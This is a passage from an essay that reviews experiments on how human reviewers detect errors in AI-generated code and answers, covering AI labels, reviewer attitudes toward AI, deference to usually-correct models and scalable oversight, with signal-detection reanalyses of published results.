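Humans wrote the code in both experiments, but people also seem to overlook security in AI output unless someone mentions it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which people programmed with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. One of the two who caught problems asked the AI whether there were any other security concerns. This can work quite well. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models that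 reviewed their own vulnerable code flagged 70 of 89 cases.

Reviewers may need to be told to look for different flaws in AI code than in human code. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared programs by human developers with programs by three language models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused parts, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk vulnerabilities. The human code had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. Those models are now old and the pattern may have changed, so anyone writing a targeted instruction needs recent information about where the system fails. The same presumably applies to prose, where "recalculate every ratio" helps only if the model makes mistakes with ratios.

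### An AI label buys more time

A label saying that an AI wrote the code is easier to write than an instruction to look for security flaws, because the person writing it doesn't need to know where the errors are likely to be. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested such a label on 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations. Each reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

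Humans had written all of the code. The researchers took it from pre-October 2021 versions of open-source projects and planted some faults in it. In two of the four files, they labeled certain passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool. Some reviewers saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the label's effect from the quality of the code.

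The researchers measured total fixation time and saccade length. A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point for more than a fifth of a second, and total fixation time shows how long a reviewer spent on a passage. A saccade is the jump from one fixation to the next. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading, so the researchers used saccade length as a measure of thoroughness.

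Reviewers spent longer on labeled code, especially where it was complex. One six-line passage took about 15 seconds on average, and the label added about 5 seconds, or 33 percent. For a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. The label made little difference to very short passages, and its estimated effect on jump length was close to zero.

The claim that reviewers spent more time on labeled code is well supported, but the claim that they gave it the same scrutiny is more doubtful. A reviewer who reads a passage twice, or stops to work out what a line does, spends more time without making shorter jumps, and most people would call that a more careful review. The label also came with highlighting and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers said they had used the prompt. Some of the extra time may have gone into comparing the code with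 the prompt, which reviewers couldn't do for unlabeled code. A bare "AI-generated" tag might have a smaller effect.

More importantly, Khojah and colleagues did not score whether reviewers found the planted faults, and told them in advance that their performance would not be assessed. The extra 15 seconds may have led reviewers to find more faults, raise more false alarms, or neither. Many reviewers said in interviews that they read the labeled code more thoroughly, but that is weak evidence that they found more faults.

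The interviews show that the label meant different things to different reviewers. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code, while 12 said they changed their criteria. Among those 12, reviewers who trusted AI more looked for problems of style and consistency, and those who trusted it less checked the logic. Two reviewers could therefore spend the same extra time on a passage with a logical error when only one of them was checking the logic.

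### Better repairs, at the price of more effort

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how successfully 28 participants, mostly students, checked and repaired code by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, in three small Java projects. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make representative errors. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, it wrote code that gave a lion feathers. The researchers told a random half of the participants beforehand that Copilot had written the code. Everyone had 20 minutes per project and could use Copilot to help.

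| Average | Told that Copilot wrote it | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | .042 |
| Self-reported effort | 6.39 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | .050 |
| Uses of code-tracing tools | 4.6 | 2.8 | .078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | .093 |

The informed group repaired between one and two more of the 12 errors per person. They did better on eight errors, equally well on three and worse on one. They also looked at the material for longer and reported more effort.

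The result is encouraging but fragile. Each group had only 14 people, and the p-value for repairs is just below the usual .05 threshold, even though the study made many comparisons. The informed group also used Copilot nearly twice as often, so Copilot may account for some of the extra repairs, although the difference in use could be chance. Tang and colleagues scored only the repair of real errors, so the success rate would not show whether the informed participants also rewrote code that had been working.

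*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the label in this experiment neither checked the code nor established that it was defective. Any improvement had to come from what participants did after learning that an AI had written the code. Of the 14 participants who weren't told, 11 said they hadn't realized that it came from a language model.

The label could help by removing the benefit of the doubt. In one of Tang and colleagues' projects, Copilot had copied the sample answers into the program instead of calculating them. A participant who saw these unexplained numbers was "really confused" and thought they must have some special meaning. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason, but that the same code from an AI would immediately look suspicious.

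This change in attitude is useful when the odd code is a mistake, but it produces a false alarm when the oddity is deliberate and correct. A fair test of a label therefore needs both kinds of code.

### The label with right and wrong code

In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants each review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. It was labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, and the surrounding code was either simple or complex.

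The label had no statistically significant effect on these decisions, but complexity did, with reviewers accepting incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label may still have some effect, but if it greatly improved people's judgment, an experiment of this size would probably have detected it.

Singh and colleagues' findings make Khojah and colleagues' result look less useful. The extra reading time that Khojah and colleagues found was mainly on complex code, which is also where Singh and colleagues found that people accept more bad revisions. But they found no evidence that the AI label changed the effect of complexity. If Singh and colleagues' participants also spent longer on revisions with an AI label, the extra time did not noticeably improve their decisions.

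The difference from Tang and colleagues' result may be due to the task. Their participants could spend 20 minutes running the program, tracing its parts and rewriting it, so they had ways to use extra effort. Someone deciding whether to accept a short revision has fewer ways to check a suspicion. The smaller study's result may also just be due to chance.

A label can also change a decision when the options do not differ in quality. For *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each choice, the researchers falsely said that a human had written one of the repairs and let the participant choose again. Most participants ignored the label, but there were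 signs of a tendency to switch to the supposedly human repair, and some people admitted the bias.

The code was the same in both choices. A preference rater is in much the same position, so labeling only one of two outputs could bias the rater's choice and therefore the training data.

Reviewers say they are much stricter when AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1 percent said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes. The share who would block a change while they still had doubts was 19.4 percent for human-written code and 43.9 percent for AI-written code. This amounts to a lower criterion for blocking AI-written changes, but Singh and colleagues' participants showed no clear sign of behaving this way. Survey wording may contribute to the difference between what reviewers say and what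 they do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) acknowledges that its questionnaire mentioned low-effort AI contributions and stricter review criteria, which could easily have primed respondents to give stricter answers.

### Looking longer and knowing what to look for

In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, but not significantly more likely to find the use of MD5. The developers chose how long to spend, so this is only a correlation, but it makes sense that more time would help with some flaws and not others. A patient reviewer can find the password by following what the program writes to its log, but a reviewer who believes that MD5 is secure won't see its use as a flaw, however long they look at the code.

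The explanations from reviewers who received the plain security instruction fit this account. Those who still missed the logged password most often said they had overlooked it, while those who missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. The instruction also remained strongly associated with detection after the researchers controlled for how long the review took, which suggests that it did more than slow developers down and also directed them to the relevant part of what they knew.

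An AI label can do something similar for reviewers who know how AI code tends to fail. They will check whether the program calculates its answer or has copied the example. But 20 of Tang and colleagues' 28 participants had never used Copilot before, and for such people the label is mostly a reason to worry. A label that also named the likely errors might give reviewers a reason to spend more time and specific problems to look for, but none of these experiments tested one.

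## Reviewers who already like or distrust AI

In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, what reviewers looked for in AI-labeled code depended partly on how much they already trusted AI. In a much larger study, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People with a less favorable view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also wrongly flagged more correct figures.

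### Ten emissions figures

Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one at a time. Such tables divide a company's emissions into Scope 1 (its own operations), Scope 2 (the electricity it buys) and Scope 3 (other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers). Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a set of course slides, show a flawed item from the experiment:

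| Year | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Total CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0 | 0 | 860 | 860 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 533 | 533 |

The participant reads the statement "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 523, according to the AI" beside the table and has to mark it correct or incorrect. The table shows 533, so comparing the digits is enough to find the error.

The researchers wrote all of these suggestions themselves, copying four kinds of error that language models had made with similar tables. Some suggestions had an altered digit, some came from the wrong year or scope, and some broke the rules about which emissions count. Participants could always see the source, and the rules stayed at the bottom of every screen.

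The first three tables were part of the experimental treatment, and Beck and colleagues scored only the other seven. Four of those had flawed suggestions and three had sound ones. Undercorrection is their term for the share of flawed suggestions that a participant accepts, which is the miss rate. Overcorrection is the share of sound suggestions that a participant flags, or the false-alarm rate. Seven verdicts per person are far too few to estimate an individual's d′, but they are enough to compare large groups.

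### Early errors, a bonus and some extra typing

The researchers varied three features of the task at random. One was the accuracy of the first three suggestions, which were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to the seven verdicts that followed. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either had firm beliefs about AI already or judged each table afresh. Another possible reason is that participants apparently got no feedback, so anyone who overlooked the early errors had no reason to think the AI was doing badly. A result based on three tables also doesn't show what people would learn from a longer track record with feedback.

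Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10 percent. The bonus had no meaningful effect either. But it was worth only 7.5 pence on average, on top of £1.95 for the task, so this is a weak test of whether money helps. The bonus also rewarded accuracy, which gave participants no reason to flag more items indiscriminately, and it couldn't teach them accounting rules they didn't understand.

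The third feature was the effort required to flag an error. Half of the participants only had to click "incorrect", while the other half also had to type the right value. Those who had to type accepted more of the flawed suggestions, the result Beck and colleagues emphasize in their abstract, but they also flagged fewer of the sound ones. Overall, they were slightly more accurate, with 68 percent of their verdicts correct against 66 percent for the other half (p = .028).

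The accuracy result fits poorly with the abstract's explanation that people take mental shortcuts. After the researchers' regression adjusted for participants' characteristics, the typing requirement made no significant difference to accuracy. The abstract of the published version, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), still reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors but gives no accuracy figure for the typing requirement.

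*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, gives the full regression table. We can use it to calculate rates for the regression's reference case, an Asian American woman aged 18 to 34 who was among the fastest quarter of participants, had no bonus and saw three correct suggestions at the start. For her, the typing requirement significantly lowers the false-alarm rate, from about 37 to 32 percent. The miss rate rises from about 32 to 34 percent, but this change is not significant. In signal detection terms, c rises from −0.08 to 0.03. The estimated d′ also rises, from 0.80 to 0.88, but this is well within the margin of error.

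Laziness can explain why people flag less when flagging takes more work, but not why false alarms fell at least as much as hits. Having to type a correct value may have forced people to look for one. A participant who wrongly doubts 533 has to go back to the table for a replacement, and may find that 533 was right.

If the lost corrections are a concern, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the right values. This makes sense where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, but otherwise these results give little reason to pay for a second group.

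### Sharper and a little harsher

The researchers measured attitudes with a six-question survey about AI and automation, which 3,187 Americans completed. A week later they invited these people to a seemingly unrelated task, so that the survey would be less likely to influence their answers. Only 1,230 completed the task. The researchers recruited the remaining participants separately and had no measure of their attitudes.

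Beck and colleagues divided the surveyed participants into quartiles by attitude toward AI. Participants in the two less favorable quartiles corrected more suggestions, missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms than those in the other two, and were more accurate overall. The researchers show the quartile results only in a chart, without exact values, but the regression in Beck's dissertation compares the two halves of the sample.

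In the regression, the log-odds of missing an error are −0.775 for the reference case with a less favorable view of AI, which corresponds to a miss rate of 31.5 percent. A more favorable view adds 0.323, which brings the log-odds to −0.452. This corresponds to a miss rate of 38.9 percent and a hit rate of 61.1 percent. The same steps give the false-alarm rates, and d′ and c are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

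| View of AI | Flawed suggestions flagged | Sound suggestions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less favorable | 68.5% | 37.4% | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| More favorable | 61.1% | 34.7% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Not surveyed | 62.9% | 36.9% | 0.66 | 0.00 |

By these estimates, people less favorable to AI were both more ready to flag outputs, like Skeptic A, and better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, like Skeptic B. The difference in d′ is about 0.13, a little over twice its approximate standard error, so it is probably real but small. It also accounts for most of their roughly three-point advantage in accuracy. If the more favorable participant became as ready to flag as the less favorable one, but no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, her accuracy would rise by less than one point.

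That gap also depends on how many of the AI's suggestions were flawed. Four of the seven scored suggestions were, so participants who flagged many suggestions were often right. At the rates in the table, the less favorable participant gives more correct verdicts only if more than about 27 percent of the suggestions are flawed. If 5 percent were flawed, she would be right 63 percent of the time and the more favorable participant 65 percent. Her higher d′ would still be useful, but her extra false alarms would outnumber her extra hits.

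The regression table in the dissertation doesn't support the abstract's claim that attitude is the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. A more favorable attitude lowers the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.12, while the largest difference between ethnic groups is 0.35. Taking longer than the fastest quarter of participants raises the log-odds by 0.27 to 0.29. The slowest participants were no more accurate than those in the middle, so nearly all of that benefit comes from not being in the fastest quarter. Later versions of the analysis may rank the predictors differently, but on these figures, rushed reviewers are a bigger concern for managers than reviewers who like AI.

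### Why this doesn't show that suspicion helps

Nobody assigned these attitudes, so the less favorable participants may simply have been more knowledgeable or more careful. The regression adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, so slower reading probably isn't the explanation, but it doesn't adjust for education or skill with figures. Making people more skeptical might therefore not improve their d′.

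The participants who skipped the survey give another reason for doubt. They presumably held a range of views on AI, so if attitude were the whole explanation, their d′ should fall between those of the other two groups. Instead, their estimated d′ is as low as that of the more favorable half. They may have been unusually favorable to AI, or the less favorable people who came back a week later may have been particularly conscientious. The differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

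Beck and colleagues call the less favorable participants "skeptical", a word that can also mislead. The dissertation divides participants at the middle of the sample. If most of them liked AI, someone just below that line might still like it quite well, and the comparison would be between mild and strong enthusiasm.

### Errors that a wary reader still misses

Participants' success varied far more with the kind of error than with their attitude. They caught 82 percent of altered digits and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or scope, but only 31 percent of the errors they needed to understand the rules to catch. The highest and lowest of these rates differ by 51 percentage points, while the estimated difference between the two attitude groups is about 7 points.

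On one table, from the phone company BlackBerry, the suggestion was right, but participants flagged it 79 percent of the time. To recognize that it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions either from the electricity contracts they have signed (market-based) or from the average emissions of the local grid (location-based). Participants flagged the flawed suggestions that required knowledge of accounting rules 31 percent of the time. A reader who became more suspicious without learning any accounting would flag more of both the sound and the flawed suggestions.

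The BlackBerry table also distorts the false-alarm rate. It appears to be one of the three sound tables among the seven scored. If so, it alone accounts for about 26 percentage points of the roughly 35 percent rate. Most of the measured overcorrection would then be confusion about one technical distinction, and the other two sound tables would have caused few false alarms.

Attitude may have mattered less where participants lacked knowledge, but this is an inference, because Beck and colleagues do not report how the two attitude groups did on each kind of error. The inference is reasonable because comparing 523 with 533 takes only the willingness to look, which a wary reader is more likely to have. But disliking AI has no obvious connection with understanding a definition well enough to decide whether an emissions figure fits it.

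Larger errors are also easier to catch, even for experts. In *EduPanel*, experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 29 percent of the planted errors that were two points off, 41 percent of those three points off and 55 percent of those four points off.

### The same pattern with faces, and a different one with lies

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a similar link in a different task. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, and asked which were which. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI for some participants and from humans for others. Half of the predictions were right.

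Pearson and colleagues count a hit when a participant judges a face correctly and the guidance is right, and a false alarm when the participant judges it incorrectly and the guidance is wrong. In both cases the participant agreed with the guidance, so d′ here measures how well people told right guidance from wrong, and a negative c means they tended to follow it. The researchers interpret their negative c as a tendency to call faces real, but that doesn't follow from their definitions. On average, the group with AI guidance agreed with it on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.85 and a c of about −0.29, close to the published 0.87 and −0.32.

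Among people with AI guidance, d′ fell by 0.19 for each one-point increase in positive attitude toward AI on a five-point scale (p = .008), while attitude had no significant effect on c. This looks like Skeptic B's advantage without the harshness. The scale that predicted d′ consisted of negative statements, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister", and participants who rejected those statements did worse. Agreement with positive statements about AI made no significant difference. Having some misgivings seems to have helped, whether or not a person also saw benefits in AI.

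Pearson and colleagues measured attitudes after the face task, so doing the task could have influenced the answers. They suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, because they found no such link among participants with supposedly human guidance. But a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. On average, the groups had similar accuracy (66 percent with AI guidance and 67 percent with supposedly human guidance) and followed the guidance about equally often.

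People who ignore guidance also have an advantage when it is wrong half the time. Participants who said they always used it were right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who said they never used it. With an accurate AI, a distrustful person would have had less of an advantage and might have done worse by rejecting its help.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) illustrates that risk. In its deception-detection experiment, participants who thought that they or the average human could do better than the AI tended to depart further from its judgments. This result measures disagreement, which is useful only when the AI is wrong, and as the title indicates, some of the judgments people rejected were right. The participants' beliefs were also partly a response to the AI's performance, since those given a less accurate AI were more likely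 to think it was worse than the average human, by about a third of a standard deviation.

### Choosing reviewers by attitude

Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they evaluate AI systems. They recommend measuring reviewers' attitudes in advance where possible and choosing a varied group. The worry is plausible, but their study tested crowdworkers, and AI researchers' knowledge of how models fail might more than make up for their favorable view of AI.

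Attitude is also a very indirect way to find good reviewers when an organization can test how well they detect errors. Eckman and colleagues recommend that annotators pass a "gold set" of items with known answers before they start work. For checking AI output, the set would need both flawed and sound items, including some that reviewers can judge only if they know the rules. A candidate who dislikes AI and flags everything would then fail, but an AI enthusiast who knows what market-based emissions are could pass.

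## Reviewers who know the model is usually right

Many people who check AI output know that most of it is right, which gives them a reason to trust each answer before they have checked it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people with this expectation who had plenty of time to check and could use the web freely. After doing their research, the participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

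### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Most participants had no training in any of these subjects.

For each question, participants used a slider to show how probable they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and moved the slider again. The researchers had told them the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75 percent.

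Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received six research questions for each answer, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its work. One item was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, and the research questions it marked as most important were about what the two words mean. Reviewers can look up those meanings in an online dictionary, but they can't use one to determine whether a statement falls under an exception to the hearsay rule.

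A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also reports on ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.75 | – |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| People with GPT-4's answer and research questions | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| People with web search only | 0.73 | 0.12 |

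The research questions made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .19), and neither group beat GPT-4.

The standard deviations suggest that participants relied heavily on GPT-4. If they had all accepted every answer, they would all have scored 36 out of 48. The standard deviation was about two questions among people who saw only GPT-4's answer, compared with about six among the ten people who used web search alone. Two of those ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, although ten separately recruited people are too few to establish this.

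An average of 0.74 is about 35.5 of the 48 questions, half a question less than a participant would get by accepting everything. Participants must have rejected slightly more right answers than wrong ones. For example, someone who caught three of the 12 wrong answers would also have rejected three or four of the 36 right ones. Their hit rate would be 25 percent and their false-alarm rate about 10 percent, giving a d′ of about 0.6. Such a reviewer has some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones but is no more accurate than someone who accepts everything.

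### From "nothing contradicted it" to certainty

On average, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, but the odds participants gave it grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among the last 39 participants, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

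One participant's notes show how this can happen. The AI's answer was wrong, but after using all the research questions, the participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. The note ends, "I really could have answered that the answer is 100% A."

Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the search would have found one if the answer were wrong. Suppose a participant's research turns up a contradiction for 30 percent of wrong answers and, through some misunderstanding, for 5 percent of right ones. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, the participant would find no contradiction for about 71 right answers and 17 or 18 wrong ones. About 80 percent of these answers are right, so finding no contradiction should raise confidence in an answer from 75 to 80 percent. Even if the research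 turned up a contradiction for 90 percent of wrong answers, confidence should rise only to about 97 percent.

The participants' searches were probably much weaker than that. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of the research questions it suggested were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. On Lojban, the figure was 4 out of 18. A participant could follow most of these suggestions, confirm one detail after another, and still miss the mistake.

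The research questions may even have led people to doubt GPT-4 mainly when it was right. People who received the questions became just as confident in its wrong answers as people who didn't, but their confidence in its right answers rose less.

### Why deferring makes sense

Another participant admitted to understanding only parts of a legal question and leaned toward the AI's answer because it was usually correct. This is a good strategy for a non-expert who wants to get as many answers right as possible. If someone whose guesses are right 55 percent of the time disagrees with GPT-4, and the two make mistakes independently, the odds are still about 2.5 to 1 in favor of GPT-4.

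Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment shows that people can do worse than a model when they don't defer to it enough. The 192 participants each answered four questions on similar subjects. They could question GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four, but couldn't search the web. Participants got 55 percent right before the conversation. Afterward, those who had only talked to the model got 69 percent right, significantly less than GPT-3.5's 75 percent. Those who had first read its arguments for both answers got 73 percent.

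The published totals imply that participants rejected 72 of the 192 wrong answers and about 103 of the 576 right ones, which gives a d′ of 0.60 and a c of 0.62. This d′ slightly overstates their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, because in 20 of the 72 cases GPT-3.5 itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

Right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, so a reviewer trying to maximize accuracy should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least three times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.60 would rarely see evidence that strong, and would get 75.3 percent right by following this rule perfectly, compared with 75 percent by accepting every answer. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.17, like Skeptic B, could reach about 89 percent.

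However, complete deference is useless as oversight. A reviewer who accepts every output scores 75 percent but catches no errors, and the developer learns nothing from the verdicts. If the model's accuracy improves to 95 percent, the reviewer's score also rises to 95 percent, but the reviewer still catches no errors.

Newer work also shows that people often defer to wrong answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions from a low-confidence set, where human judgment should matter most. They adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Participants who worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same pattern.

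Hearing the case for the other answer may also help. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, people who read arguments for both answers did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, although their overall gain was not significant. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar contrast among participants, about half of whom started with a wrong belief about the topic. Debate helped them correct their judgments, but hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51 to 49 percent.

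### An earlier success that deference may explain

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had reported a more encouraging result. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems in a way that still works when the systems know more than their supervisors. Participants answered four-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark based largely on practice exams. People alone and the model alone each got 57.2 percent right, but people who could question the model in a chat got 75.4 percent.

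Participants reported testing the model by asking it for definitions before asking for an answer, posing each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the chat to see whether it contradicted itself.

A much simpler strategy could produce almost the same score. Someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so people who knew about 43 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57.2 percent. If they copied the model instead of guessing, they would get 43 percent plus 57.2 percent of the remaining 57 percent, or about 75.6 percent. This assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. If the model got only half of those right, the total would be about 71 percent.

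Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants sent more messages when they didn't get the right answer (5.6 on average) than when they did (4.5). In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. This fits the simple strategy, but it is weak evidence that questioning the model didn't help, because harder questions lead to longer conversations. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

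It explains less of the gain on the study's other task. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. People alone got 48.6 percent right, the model alone 59.2 percent, and the two together 76.8 percent. The same arithmetic predicts about 72 percent. On this task, participants could check the model's answers against the story by asking for a quotation and then looking for it in the text.

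Both results come from very few people. Bowman and colleagues used five participants per task and excluded the best participant from each because those two could outperform the model on their own. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which real reviewers rarely see.

If the gain on exam questions came mostly from what people already knew, it will shrink as models improve. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, the same strategy would give about 97 percent accuracy.

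### Is it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. The case for this is stronger than it looks from the accuracy figures. A single search can mislead anyone, but correctly weighed evidence favors the truth on average. Across many wrong answers, good research should therefore lower people's average log-odds that those answers are right, or at worst leave them unchanged.

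This argument applies only if participants trusted GPT-4 about the right amount before they started their research, since people who trusted it too little would have had reason to trust it more. Their initial trust seems to have been close to the right amount. Someone who gave each of GPT-4's answers a 75 percent probability would give the correct answers average log-odds of 0.55. For participants without the research questions, the average just after reading GPT-4's answer was about 0.54.

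After their research, people's average score rose to 1.31, but overconfidence raises this score when the model is usually right. Someone who gave every GPT-4 answer 99 percent confidence would average 2.30 without getting any more questions right. The rise in people's confidence in wrong answers is better evidence of how well they judged.

Another explanation is that the web was misleading. GPT-4 learned from a great deal of online text, so a page that encourages a wrong reading of a legal rule could have led both GPT-4 and the person checking it to the same error. Comparing GPT-4's errors, question by question, with those of the ten people who used only web search would help test this. If those people made the same errors without seeing GPT-4's answers, trust in GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation.

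The experiment also can't isolate the effect of knowing that the model is usually right, because the researchers told everyone the same thing. Participants might have become just as confident after reading a persuasive argument from a source they knew nothing about.

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) varied how accurate people expected the AI to be. Participants judged whether faces were real or computer-generated, and saw an AI's prediction for each one. The AI's actual accuracy was either 60 or 90 percent, and the researchers told participants it was either 60 or 90 percent. Each of the four combinations had about 50 people, and everyone judged the same images.

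| Actual accuracy | Stated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

The higher stated figure raised agreement by only 3 to 4 points, and with groups this small, neither increase is clearly different from zero. (Agreement was also higher with the more accurate AI whatever figure people saw, so they apparently learned something from its predictions.)

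We can also use these averages to estimate agreement with right and wrong predictions separately. For the 60 percent AI, the higher stated figure raised agreement with right predictions from about 63 to 67 percent and with wrong ones from about 45 to 48 percent. The estimated d′ hardly changed, from 0.45 to 0.48, while c rose from 0.10 to 0.20. These differences are small, but they suggest that the expectation made people more willing to accept predictions without making them worse at telling right from wrong.

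Knowing a system's accuracy can still help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, people who knew the AI's accuracy relied less on weak AI advisors and avoided the losses others suffered by following them.

Boyd and colleagues' participants had no source to consult, so their expectations had little chance to affect how they looked for evidence. A better test of Recchia and colleagues' explanation would vary the model's stated accuracy in the research task. Two groups could get the same 24 questions, half of which the model gets wrong, plus a second set of 24 that differs between groups. The model would be right on all of the second set for one group and on half of it for the other. The researchers could then truthfully tell the first group that the model is right 75 percent of the time and the second that it is right 50 percent of the time, and compare the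 groups' verdicts on the shared questions. If only c differed, the expectation would have changed how readily people accept an answer. A lower d′ in the 75 percent group would suggest that the expectation had also made their research worse. A third group that saw no AI answers would show how much confidence rises from research alone.

### Flaws that leave nothing to contradict

A reviewer who looks for contradictions will have particular trouble with an argument that leaves out a necessary step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people. Each person saw a picture, a short social scenario, and an AI's verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable, with its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and planted a single type of flaw in the rest. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated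 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Flagged as flawed | d′ | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

Participants missed about 60 percent of the omissions. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, and so disagreed with the researchers that leaving it out was a flaw. But omissions are probably common in practice. When Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced without planted errors, omissions were the most frequent flaw, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 percent of cases.

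Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. They flagged 40.5 percent of the reasoning when it used phrases like "without doubt", compared with 47.0 percent when the wording was neutral. These rates appear to include sound reasoning, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms.

Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust in the system (0.82). Participants who missed a planted flaw rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost the same as for sound reasoning, while those who caught one rated it at 1.99. Park and colleagues conclude that agreement is the dominant influence on trust, even when the reasoning is flawed.

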